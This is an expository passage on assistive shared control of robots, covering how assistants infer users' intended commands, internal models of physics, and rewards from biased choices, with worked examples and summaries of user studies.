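Some people with severe motor impairments control a wheelchair or robot by sipping and puffing through a straw. The device recognises four inputs: hard and soft sips, and hard and soft puffs. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) explains that slips are common because the user has to both move the robot and switch between modes by breath. Breath is hard to regulate, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw makes it harder.

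Their model separates three things that a simpler model would merge: the action *a* that the user wants from the robot, the input the user means to give, and the input the device measures. The probability of each action given the measured input is then

p(a | measured) ∝ p(a) × Σ p(measured | intended) × p(intended | a)

where the sum runs over the possible intended inputs. The term p(a) comes from what the user is likely to want at this point in the task. The term p(intended | a) allows for a user who forgets which input does what, and p(measured | intended) for one who remembers but puffs too softly.

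In this example with invented numbers, a hard puff switches modes and a soft puff moves the robot. At this point in the task, the user wants to switch modes with probability 0.95 and move the robot with probability 0.05. The user picks the right kind of puff 90% of the time. An intended hard puff comes out soft 20% of the time, and an intended soft puff comes out soft 90% of the time. The probability that the device measures a soft puff is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 if the user wants to switch, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 if the user wants to move. Weighting these by 0.95 and 0.05 and normalizing gives an 86% chance that the user wanted to switch modes, even though the device measured a soft puff.

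In Gopinath and colleagues' method, the assistant steps in only if the most probable input differs from the measured one and the probabilities are concentrated enough, as judged by their entropy. It then either blocks the command (filtered assistance) or replaces it with the inferred one (corrective assistance).

They tested both with ten people. To measure each person's memory for the controls, they showed a robot action and asked for the matching input. To measure slips, they named an input, such as "soft puff", and asked the person to produce it. The participants then steered a simulated robot along set paths, making 360 attempts in total with a limit of 50 seconds each. Correction gave the shortest times and significantly more successes than no help, and it lowered reported workload. In successful attempts, both kinds of help kept mode switches to the minimum of five, while people without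 help made up to three times as many.

Blocking was the slowest condition, slower even than no help. The three modes were arranged in a ring, so two switches in the wrong direction reached the same mode as one in the right direction. Blocking prevented this detour, so users had to work out the correct input. They still rated blocking as more efficient and easier to use than no help. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that it could be useful for training.

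The assistant in this study had a large advantage because it had access to the path, and therefore to the best action at every moment. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall moved to a real arm with seven joints and removed that advantage. Their assistant assumed only that users don't mean to hit things. When a command would cause a collision, it inferred what the user had probably meant, and it blocked the command if that inference was too uncertain.

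Two people with spinal cord injuries used the robot arm to move a cup from a shelf to a table, twice with help and twice without. Without help, the first participant had no collisions in one attempt and two in the other, and the second had five and six. Neither had any collisions with help. The second participant also took less time with help, about 350 seconds per attempt compared with 455 and 528 without it, but there were more mode switches, 171 and 206 compared with 135 and 126. Some of these switches may have been the assistant's own corrections or wrong guesses. Both participants found the robot obstructive. The test shows that the method can run on a real arm, but two people making four attempts each are too few to show how much it usually helps.

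### Few inputs for many joints

Control modes can mislead the assistant even if the user never slips. Suppose one cup is straight ahead, another is ahead and to the left, and the user has to switch modes to move sideways. An assistant that expects a diagonal path to the left cup will count every forward push as evidence for the cup straight ahead, even if the user wants the left one.

The remedy is to compute Q only for the movements available in the current mode and the mode switch itself, and to include the switching time in the cost-to-go. Forward pushes then count about equally for both cups until the arm draws level with the left-hand one. Switching to sideways movement is strong evidence for that cup.

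Better controls can avoid much of the problem. Maniformer timed people using a mobile robot to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind them. When people controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers, the median time was 35.7 seconds. It fell to 26.7 seconds when software moved the waist automatically, and to 16.7 when the operator's headset also steered the base and head. In a wiping task, the same changes cut the time from 27.0 to 15.3 seconds. Robots trained on recordings with detours kept about 90% of the extra distance, so they can learn detours that the controls forced on the operator.

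### Changing what the user sees

The assistant can also try to prevent errors by changing the user's view. Reddy's thesis calls this assistive state estimation, and the work also appeared as *Assisted Perception* (2020). The beliefs here are about the state of the device, such as where a car is on the road, and not about the user's goal. From the available images, the assistant chooses the one that minimises

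Σ b(s) × log (b(s) ÷ b_user(s | image))

where *b* is the assistant's own belief about the state and b_user is its prediction of what the user will believe after seeing the image. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two beliefs match. If the assistant is 90% sure that the car has reached a bend, an image that leaves the user 80% sure scores 0.04 and one that leaves the user 50% sure scores 0.37, so the assistant shows the first.

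The assistant can help before it has any idea what the user wants, because its objective doesn't contain a goal. But it needs a model of how the user interprets images. If the designer can't supply one, the user attempts some tasks and says after each attempt what the task was. The assistant then learns the model by looking for the beliefs that would make the user's actions sensible for those tasks.

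Reddy tested the method on four tasks with the same twelve people. In a driving game, the video alternated between playing live for a quarter of a second and freezing on the last image for a quarter of a second. People could see that the picture was late but still steered as if it were current. During each freeze, the assistant used a neural network to predict the present scene from the earlier images and the user's steering, and showed the prediction instead of the frozen image. Scores rose significantly. Agreement with "I was able to keep the car on the road" rose from 1.67 to 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. With simulated drivers and delays of up to a second, longer delays lowered scores with or without the assistant, but it helped most when the delay was long.

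In a spacecraft-landing game, people tended to notice a tilt too late. The assistant learned how much each person underestimated the tilt indicator, then exaggerated the indicator to compensate. The average tilt fell significantly. People agreed slightly more that they could tell when the craft was tilted (6.33 compared with 5.67), but their agreement that they could straighten it in time did not rise significantly.

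The other two tasks showed how much depends on the user model. In one, people navigated a grid using hints about nearby objects, some of which were missing from their maps. When the assistant assumed a complete map, people found its hints no more helpful than unselected ones. After it learned which objects they ignored, they reached the goal significantly faster than without help. In the other task, people identified handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time, and choosing informative rows raised average accuracy only from 71.7% to 74.2%.

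Reddy could not measure what the participants believed, so an exaggerated tilt may simply have prompted them to press sooner. All of them played the landing game without help first, although their performance was fairly flat until the help began. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is stronger in simulation. In a model of a house, the method made a simulated blind user's beliefs about its position more accurate, and the user reached its destination in every attempt, compared with 73% of attempts without help.

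Predicting the present picture is still hard outside a simple game. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) gave five publicly released video models recent frames from simulated driving and had them predict the next eight, about half a second of video. No model was at once accurate, stable from frame to frame and fast enough for live use. Adapting the models to driving might well help, but Khalil and Kwon did not do this. Another option is to predict numbers instead of pictures. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes shared-control systems that use a model of the robot's motion to update late measurements and avoid collisions.

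### What hesitation reveals

The time a user takes to choose can itself be evidence. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. A stronger preference makes it drift towards its boundary faster. If the boundaries are half a unit either side of the start, the noise has unit variance and the drift is *v*, then

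P(choosing the preferred option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−v))

average decision time = tanh(v/2) ÷ 2v

The first line is the noisy-rational model for two options, with *v* equal to β times the difference in Q. The second line gives the average decision time, which adds information that the choice alone hardly contains. Doubling *v* from 3 to 6 raises the probability of choosing the preferred cup from 95% to 99.8%, a difference that would take many choices to detect. But it also cuts the average decision time by almost half, from 0.15 to 0.08 seconds if the model's unit of time is one second.

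Recent work uses response times to learn rewards from comparisons between two options. Averaging the choices, counted as +1 or −1, and dividing by twice the average time gives *v*. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot always adapt to a new person from a set of example choices alone, and shows how response times make this possible. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a training method in which small errors in the model of timing do not bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people also use response times to judge how strongly others prefer something, for instance when bargaining.

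These methods deal with people comparing options rather than steering a device, and in shared control the measured time also includes seeing and moving. Adding the 213 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured turns 0.15 and 0.08 seconds into roughly 0.36 and 0.30. One person's simple reaction times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, so the assistant can infer little from a single press. It would also mistake a delay caused by late video or an unfamiliar key for a weak preference, unless it compares only presses made under the same conditions. Some users also hesitate because they are waiting to see what the arm will do.

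## Users who misunderstand how the machine moves

A user can press the intended button at the right moment and still go wrong, because the machine does not move as the user expects. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic experiment in which people's judgments about projectiles came closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. A driver who does this brakes too late on an icy road, and will probably do the same next time.

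They propose judging each action by the user's internal model, meaning what the user thinks each action will do. An action that looks poor given how the machine really moves may be nearly the best one given how the user thinks it moves. An assistant that knows the internal model can treat the apparent mistake as good evidence about the user's goal.

### One release, two interpretations

Suppose the gripper on the rail has momentum and is sliding to the right. One cup is one step ahead and another is three steps ahead. The user can keep pushing, release the joystick or brake. The user underestimates how far the gripper will slide.

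| Command | Where the gripper really stops | Where the user expects it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Push on | 5 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead |
| Release | 3 steps ahead | 1 step ahead |
| Brake | 1 step ahead | 1 step back |

The user wants the near cup and releases the joystick. The penalty is one point for each step between the cup and where the gripper stops, and β is 1.

The standard method uses the real stopping places. For the near cup, pushing on, releasing and braking miss by 4, 2 and 0 steps, so the probability of releasing is e⁻² ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12. For the far cup, the misses are 2, 0 and 2 steps, and the probability of releasing is 0.79. With equal priors, the assistant wrongly assigns the far cup a probability of 0.87.

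The corrected method uses the stopping places the user expects. Releasing then has a probability of 0.79 if the user wants the near cup and 0.12 if the user wants the far one, so the belief in the near cup is 0.87.

If the user makes the same mistake on a second attempt at the same cup, the standard method assigns a probability of 0.98 to the far cup, which is the wrong one. Lowering β to 0.25 would reduce that probability after the first attempt from 0.87 to 0.60, but the far cup would still come out as more likely.

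### Learning what the user expects

Methods that learn how a machine moves usually need examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. To learn how a user thinks the machine moves, the assistant would instead need the state the user expected to follow. It can't read that state directly from a recording, which contains the state that really followed, because the user's expectation influences only their choice of action.

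Reddy and colleagues therefore record people doing tasks whose reward functions are already known, such as fetching a cup that the researcher has named. Their algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, uses the known reward to infer the user's internal model of how the machine moves, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes a model of the machine's movement as given and infers the reward.

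Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability the user gives to arriving in state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. For each training task *i*, the soft calculation used earlier to predict taxi routes becomes

Q_i(s, a) = the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × (R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′))

where V_i is the soft maximum of Q_i, as before. Researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. The only change is that T now describes the user's expectations and not the real machine. Every task has its own Q_i because its rewards differ, but all the tasks share one T because the same person is at the controls.

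One could try a candidate T, solve every task under it, check how probable the recorded actions are, and then try a better candidate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a method of this kind that economists use to infer preferences. This approach is slow when there are many states, because each new candidate requires solving the whole planning problem again.

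Reddy and colleagues avoid this by adjusting T and all the Q_i together. They represent them as tables, simple formulas or small neural networks, and measure how far they are from fitting each other:

δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation

If this error is zero everywhere, the Q_i are exactly the values that a person with the beliefs T would assign. The algorithm then minimises

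−(the sum of log π_i(a | s) over the recorded actions) + (ρ/2) × (the sum of δ_i(s, a)² over tasks, states and actions)

The first part falls as the Q values make the recorded actions more probable. The second part penalizes Q values that don't follow from T, and the constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. T appears only in the penalty, so the recordings affect it indirectly. They change the Q values, and T has to change to stay consistent with them.

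With continuous positions and speeds, the second sum would have infinitely many terms, so Reddy and colleagues compute it on a sample of states and actions, collected by letting a random policy control the machine. They also assume that the user expects a single outcome from each action, which removes the sum over s′. Rawat and Rust describe a similar objective from economics, a 2024 method by Luo and Sang that also combines the likelihood of the observed choices with a penalty on the Bellman error.

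### Why one task is not enough

Suppose the researcher always asks for the near cup, and the user releases the joystick. This suggests that the user expects the gripper to stop closer to that cup if they let go than if they keep pushing. It doesn't show how much farther the user thinks the gripper would move if they kept pushing, which could be anywhere from three steps to thirty.

If the researcher then asks for the far cup and the user keeps pushing, the user must expect continued pushing to stop the gripper closer to that cup than releasing would. If the user expects releasing to stop it one step ahead, they must expect continued pushing to stop it between one and five steps ahead, so the second task rules out thirty steps.

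Reddy and colleagues describe a more extreme failure. With only one task, the algorithm can explain the user's actions by assuming they believe every action leads to the best possible next state, such as arriving at the target. This explanation fails when the same user does several tasks with different targets, because the same command in the same state can't lead to all of them.

Even data from many tasks may not be enough to determine a fully flexible model. One of their simulations used a grid of 49 squares with four commands. For one task, a complete record of the user's behaviour gives three independent probabilities per square, or 147 numbers. But a table of what the user expects from every command in every square has 9,408 independent entries. Making every square a target would give 49 tasks and 7,203 numbers, still fewer than the table has entries.

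Their second safeguard shrinks the table. It assumes that the user only expects outcomes that some command could really produce from the current state:

T(s′ | s, a) = the sum over a′ of T_real(s′ | s, a′) × f(a′ | s, a)

Here f(a′ | s, a) is the probability that a user who gives command *a* expects the result that *a′* really has. In the grid, *f* has 588 independent entries, and four tasks supply the same number of constraints. Using *f* makes the problem far smaller, but the equal counts don't guarantee that four tasks are enough.

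The restriction can also rule out what the user actually believes. On the rail, the user expects releasing to do what braking really does, and pushing on to do what releasing really does, so *f* can represent both beliefs. But the user also expects braking to send the gripper one step back, and *f* cannot represent that belief because no command can do this from that state.

Knowing the reward also helps researchers infer beliefs outside robotics. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. The reward is simply 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Where players serve at each score therefore indicates how they think each direction affects their chances, provided that their beliefs have a fairly simple form. Economists more often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs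 match the real probabilities. Reddy and colleagues wanted to drop this assumption.

### Giving users the result they expected

Once the assistant has learned T, it can help with tasks that nobody has described to it. It treats the user's intent as the next state the user expects, and chooses the action

a = the action that minimises D(T(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

where a_user is the user's command and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that Reddy used for choosing images. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. On the rail, the user releases and expects the gripper to stop one step ahead. Only braking really stops it there, so the assistant brakes.

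The assistant doesn't need a list of goals or any belief about them, so it suits a user who wants something the designer didn't foresee. But it can't correct errors unrelated to the user's internal model. If the user understands the gripper perfectly but slips and keeps going, the assistant will carry out the mistaken command. It also needs an accurate model of the real machine to predict where each command leads.

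Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. In the grid, one user mixed up the four direction commands in the same way everywhere, so that "left" might always move down, while another mixed them up differently from square to square. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations per task and recovered the first user's beliefs much more easily than the second's. Its accuracy rose with the number of tasks. Restricting beliefs to reachable states helped with the first user but had mixed effects with the second.

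In another simulation, a user had to move a point to a target as quickly as possible. The arrow keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed the keys set its velocity and that inertia didn't exist. Without help, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly inferred both false beliefs, and with the assistant's help the point tended to go straight to the target.

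The learned model also improved inferences about rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the right reward function for the user with consistently mixed-up commands. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues first learned the user's internal model on known tasks and then used it to interpret the behaviour. Estimating the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than learning the model first, which fits a general proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's rewards from their errors.

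*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example of such a failure. A person judges short stretches of movement on a grid, wrongly believing that its left and right edges join up. A learner that assumes the person knows the real grid mistakes this false belief for a preference and gives a high reward to moving left from the leftmost square. On the real grid, that move only bumps into the edge, which the person would dislike.

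### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine training tasks. After 9 to 18 rounds of practice, twelve people played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The researchers varied which condition came first to control for the effects of practice.

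Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings, and the algorithm estimated which combination best explained how people played. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so the researchers also compared different speeds while keeping the others at their real values. The best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. People played as if the craft fell more gently than it did, and they often hit the ground.

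With the assistant, people crashed significantly less often and landed successfully significantly more often. The craft's average speed fell by 30%. People went from 18 actions a minute to 84, as they switched between thrusters more quickly to keep the craft steady.

Their answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that the assistant often did what they wanted:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
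|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows show that people agreed far more strongly that the assistant carried out their *intended* actions, even though it was replacing their commands, while the change for their actions in general was not significant. This is what we would expect if the assistant was turning their commands into the movements they had in mind. The last row shows that the task remained hard, since even with help people tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

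Nobody can observe a person's internal model directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the help as indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were accurate. They compared the assistant only with no help, and not with one that simply slowed the craft down or with the assistant without a user model that they tested in the same game. The study also provides little evidence about differences between people, because they helped each participant using a model fitted to earlier participants' play, and a model fitted afterwards to that person's own play came out the same.

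### Could slow reactions explain the result?

The fitted game speed might reflect slow reactions rather than a false belief about physics. Reddy and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from how their method works.

A player who reacts slowly keeps a thruster on after it has stopped being useful. The user model in this study has no reaction time, so it treats every moment of that delay as a new choice. In a slower game, each moment of thrust changes the craft's motion less, so holding a command too long is a smaller mistake. The algorithm can therefore make the player's actions look more sensible by inferring that the player thinks the game is slow.

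An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a player who understands the physics chooses between two commands at each of ten moments. Because of slow reactions, the player gives the right command six times and an outdated one four times. At the real speed, a wrong command loses two points, so with β = 1 the model assigns it a probability of 0.12. At half speed, it loses one point and the probability is 0.27. The ten commands are therefore about eight times as probable if the model assumes the player believes in half speed, even though the player knows the real speed. Random slips would have the same effect as slow reactions.

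The help would also work for slow players, because a craft that responds more gently gives them more time. The rise in actions per minute fits either explanation. Eighteen actions a minute is one every 3.3 seconds. A simple reaction takes a fifth of a second, so basic reaction speed alone can't explain that pace, but choosing among six commands while the craft tips over takes longer.

A third explanation is that users misjudge the machine's current state. In the version of Lunar Lander that Reddy used to test altered images, the user model assumed that people misjudged the craft's tilt, and this model also led to useful help. A user model could combine a misjudged state, a wrong idea of the physics and a slow reaction, but it would need data that distinguish them. Researchers could pause the game and ask players where the craft will be in one second. With plenty of time to answer, players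 who are merely slow should get this right, while players with a false belief about the physics should still get it wrong.

Reddy and colleagues also mention the possibility that people know how a machine moves but plan with a simpler model of its motion because the full calculation is too hard. The difference may not matter for the assistant while the user is steering, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to explain the controls better or slow the machine down.

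### Evidence from brain recordings

*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) provides stronger evidence that wrong internal models cause errors. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets on a screen through a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into movement. The researchers had chosen the formula for this conversion, so they knew exactly how the interface worked. They also recorded all the activity that drove the cursor, from about 26 units (single neurons or small groups of them) in one monkey and 39 in the other.

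They also built the delay in seeing the cursor into their model. Signs of a new target appeared in the monkeys' brain activity after 100 milliseconds in one animal and 133 in the other. The model assumes that a monkey starts from the last cursor position it has seen, uses its recent commands to predict where the cursor is now, and aims straight from there to the target:

predicted state now = A × predicted state before + B × brain activity + b

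The cursor itself follows an equation of the same form, but the monkey's *A*, *B* and *b* can differ from the real ones. The researchers estimated the monkey's values from the recordings.

On trials not used for fitting, the difference between the monkeys' internal models and the real formula explained about 65% of the errors in the cursor's direction (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). Sometimes the cursor wandered when, according to the fitted internal model, the same brain activity would have sent it straight to the target. This suggests that the monkey was still aiming for the target and had not lost interest.

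Golub and colleagues checked whether the fitting alone had produced this result. When they shuffled the brain activity without changing the cursor's movements, the internal models no longer explained the errors. The pattern in the real data also did not appear in a simulation of monkeys with correct internal models and realistically noisy brain activity. The internal models fitted to the real data also explained why the cursor moved too fast when a monkey meant it to stay still and too slowly when the monkey meant it to move, although the fitting included no assumptions about speed.

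The monkeys' commands fitted the cursor's current position better than the position they had last seen, which suggests that they were compensating for the delay. An assistant for a practised user may therefore need to interpret commands using the position the user *predicts*. The people in Reddy's driving game, by contrast, steered as if the delayed image were current.

This is good evidence for the general idea, but the method doesn't carry over directly to a joystick. When Golub and colleagues fitted their model to the cursor's movements without the brain recordings, it explained none of the errors. A joystick gives an assistant only a few numbers at a time. Reddy and colleagues could manage with so little because they had to infer only a few physical settings, not the separate effect of each of dozens of neurons.

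### Users who learn

The 2018 method's simple models are also its main limitation. Reddy and colleagues report that their models of continuous tasks had at most seven physics parameters, and say that larger models would need better safeguards. A robot arm with many joints, or one that handles soft objects, could easily need more than seven parameters.

They also assume that the user's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control. The monkey experiments partly support this assumption. During ordinary trials, the monkeys' internal models stayed wrong in the same way, perhaps because the monkeys already succeeded nearly every time. But when Golub and colleagues changed the formula for one monkey, its errors grew and its internal model gradually shifted towards the new formula. The model shifted back after they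 restored the old formula.

An assistant that doesn't detect such learning will start to cause errors. Suppose the user on the rail has learned that pushing on carries the gripper five steps, and pushes on to reach an object five steps away. The assistant still acts as if the user expects three steps, so it releases, and the gripper stops two steps short. The assistance can also prevent learning, because a machine that always behaves as the user expects gives the user no reason to change those expectations.

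Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the user's internal model as changing with each observation rather than fixed. They train a neural network to predict these changes, using recordings of people operating an unfamiliar robot. They also assume that the machine's motion is roughly linear and the user's cost function roughly quadratic. This gives the noisy-rational probabilities an exact formula, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem every time the user learns something.

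Their robot uses these predictions to teach. Its reward is

−(the squared error in the user's internal model) − (the squared difference between the executed command and the user's)

so it tries to correct the user's beliefs while interfering as little as possible. This reverses the approach of Reddy and colleagues, who changed the machine's response to match the user's beliefs. In most of the simulations, the robot stopped interfering once the simulated user understood it. The exception was a robot arm whose user ignored small discrepancies, so the robot had to keep exaggerating them.

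Tian and colleagues recorded twelve people to train the network and tested the teaching on ten others. The participants pointed a finger at a webcam to steer a robot arm through four goals in a diamond pattern, while software made the arm drift in one direction. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones for the real arm when the robot taught them than when they practised alone. But the researchers measured this during the teaching sessions, so it isn't clear how well people would have steered afterwards.

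Teaching suits someone who will use the same arm every day and wants to control it independently. It is less useful for a person who can't produce the right commands even after understanding them, or who will use the machine only once.

Recent work has moved to related problems. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that estimates the limits on how deeply a person reasons while they work together, and adapts its help to those limits. It does not estimate what the person believes about the machine's physics. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who evaluate AI systems. Its model includes what an evaluator believes the system did, which may be wrong when the evaluator sees only part of its behaviour.

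## Learning a reward from biased choices

Two users may want a robot arm to bring coffee to the same place but differ in how it should get there. One wants it quickly, and the other wants it kept away from the laptop. A belief about the goal can't help the assistant distinguish these preferences, because both users have the same goal. The assistant needs a reward function that covers the whole route.

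### Maximum-entropy IRL as an algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues turned their exponential model of route choice into a method for learning such a reward. The designer first picks *features*, which are measurable properties of a route that the user might care about, and gives each one an unknown weight. A route's reward is the weighted sum of its feature counts. In this invented example, a user has steered the arm across the table ten times, and the features are the number of steps and the number of steps above the laptop.

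| Route | Steps | Steps above the laptop | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Round it | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Round it by a wide margin | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm looks for the weights that make these ten choices most probable. Under the exponential model, with β folded into the weights,

log P(route) = reward of the route − log (the sum of exp(reward) over all routes)

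Raising a weight slightly changes the first term in proportion to the route's own count of that feature. It changes the second in proportion to the average count that the model expects. Averaged over the recordings, the slope is therefore

slope for each weight = observed average count − expected average count

The user's routes average 5.8 steps, 0.4 of them above the laptop. If both weights start at zero, each route has a probability of one third under the model, and the routes average 6 steps, 0.67 of them above the laptop. Subtracting the model's averages from the user's gives slopes of −0.2 and −0.27. After these are added to the weights, each step lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and each step above the laptop lowers it by another 0.27.

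With these weights, the three routes have probabilities of 34%, 39% and 26%. The expected number of steps is 5.84, close to the observed figure. But the expected number of steps above the laptop has risen to 0.69, because penalising length makes the short route, which passes over the laptop, more likely. The next update therefore mostly changes the laptop weight. After many updates, the weights settle at −0.97 per step and −1.60 per step above the laptop, and the model reproduces the user's route frequencies of 20%, 70% and 10%.

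The assistant can then apply the weights to a new table. This user would accept about 1.6 extra steps to avoid one step above a laptop. If going round the laptop added four steps and avoided only two above it, the weights would favour going over.

For real tasks, the algorithm finds the probability of each action with the backward soft calculation described earlier, then works forwards from the start to find how often the user would visit each state. Multiplying those visits by the features gives the expected counts. If each action always has the same outcome in a given state, the log probability has only one peak, so repeated updates can't get stuck at a lower one. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features for their taxi drivers and learned one set of weights for trips to many destinations. Rawat and Rust describe a far larger application at Google Maps, which learned 360 million parameters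 from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

If the user's reward is a weighted sum of these features, an assistant that matches the user's average counts is guaranteed to earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But it will also carry coffee over the laptop one time in five, as the user does. The assistant can do better by always taking the best route under the learned weights. This removes the user's random slips, but any systematic error will already have distorted the weights.

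### A written reward as evidence

Someone may prefer to write the reward by hand rather than learn it. Suppose a carer sets up the arm on an empty table, subtracts one point per step, and finds that it works well. Later, somebody leaves a laptop on the table. An assistant that follows the written reward literally now carries coffee over the laptop, because the reward has no penalty for doing so.

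Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the reward the carer meant. They assume that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × the average intended reward of the behaviour it produces in the original setting)

On the empty table, a penalty for passing above laptops would not have changed the arm's behaviour. The carer was therefore equally likely to write this reward whether or not they wanted the arm to avoid passing above laptops, so the assistant's belief about that penalty does not change. The assistant does become more confident that short routes are good, because the carer tested that.

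The assistant must also choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose the penalty for each step above the laptop is equally likely to be 0 or 1.5 points. The direct route then loses 5.5 points on average and the route round the laptop loses 6, so an assistant that minimises the average loss still carries the coffee over the laptop. But in the worst case the direct route loses 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case, which here means going round.

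Bayes' rule requires normalising over all the rewards the carer might have written, a set that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes is known. This means solving a separate planning problem for each reward. A shortcut avoids this by finding the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original setting, treating it as β demonstrations by the carer, and running maximum-entropy IRL on them.

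The tests used a simulated robot on a grid of dirt and grass. The reward's designer had never considered lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor reading for it. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava well if the designer had written the reward in terms of those measurements, but it did worse if the reward used the output of a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

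Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. They model the designer's errors as purely random, so a designer who always underrates the same danger would mislead the robot.

### The café and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced the near-optimal planner with a model of a person who gives in to temptation. The model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward that is *d* steps away by 1 + kd, where *k* sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes,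 they switch to the $100. Exponential discounting never causes such a switch, because one day's delay always reduces a reward by the same proportion.

Their example is a person walking to lunch. In this version, with invented numbers, the café is worth 24 points and a doughnut 10. One doughnut shop is three steps away. The short road to the café takes six steps and passes a second doughnut shop at the fourth. A longer road takes eight steps and passes neither shop. Walking loses no points, and k = 1.

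At the start, the café is worth 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 and the nearer doughnut 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth 10 and the café, two steps further, only 24 ÷ 3 = 8. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change and eats a doughnut, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and takes the long road, which is worth 24 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.7.

The two planners share one formula for the value of an action:

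EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) ÷ (1 + kd) + the expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted reward, and a′ is the choice the person expects to make next. Naive planners predict that choice with a delay of d + 1, as if they would still be discounting from today's viewpoint. Sophisticated planners predict it with a delay of zero, because their future self will start discounting again from that point. Both then choose as in the noisy-rational model.

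An observer who watches the walk can run this calculation backwards. The inferred preference depends heavily on the assumed planner.

| Observed walk | If the person doesn't discount | If the person is naive | If the person is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road, then a doughnut at the second shop | Prefers doughnuts, and missed the nearer shop by mistake | The café is worth 1.75 to 3 times as much as a doughnut | Only a mistake explains it |
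| Long road to the café | Prefers the café, and took the detour by mistake | Prefers the café, and took the detour by mistake | The café is worth 2.25 to 3 times as much as a doughnut |

Evans and colleagues' program inferred the type of planner, the strength of discounting, the amount of noise, and the person's beliefs and preferences together. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two outings and took the long road to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Without time inconsistency in the model, it inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

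They compared these inferences with people's. A group of 120 people who already knew that the walker tended to prefer the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two walks. Participants without this background more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer shop. The program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency. After the three outings, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The comparison also shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, because it included no real walker whose true preferences were known.

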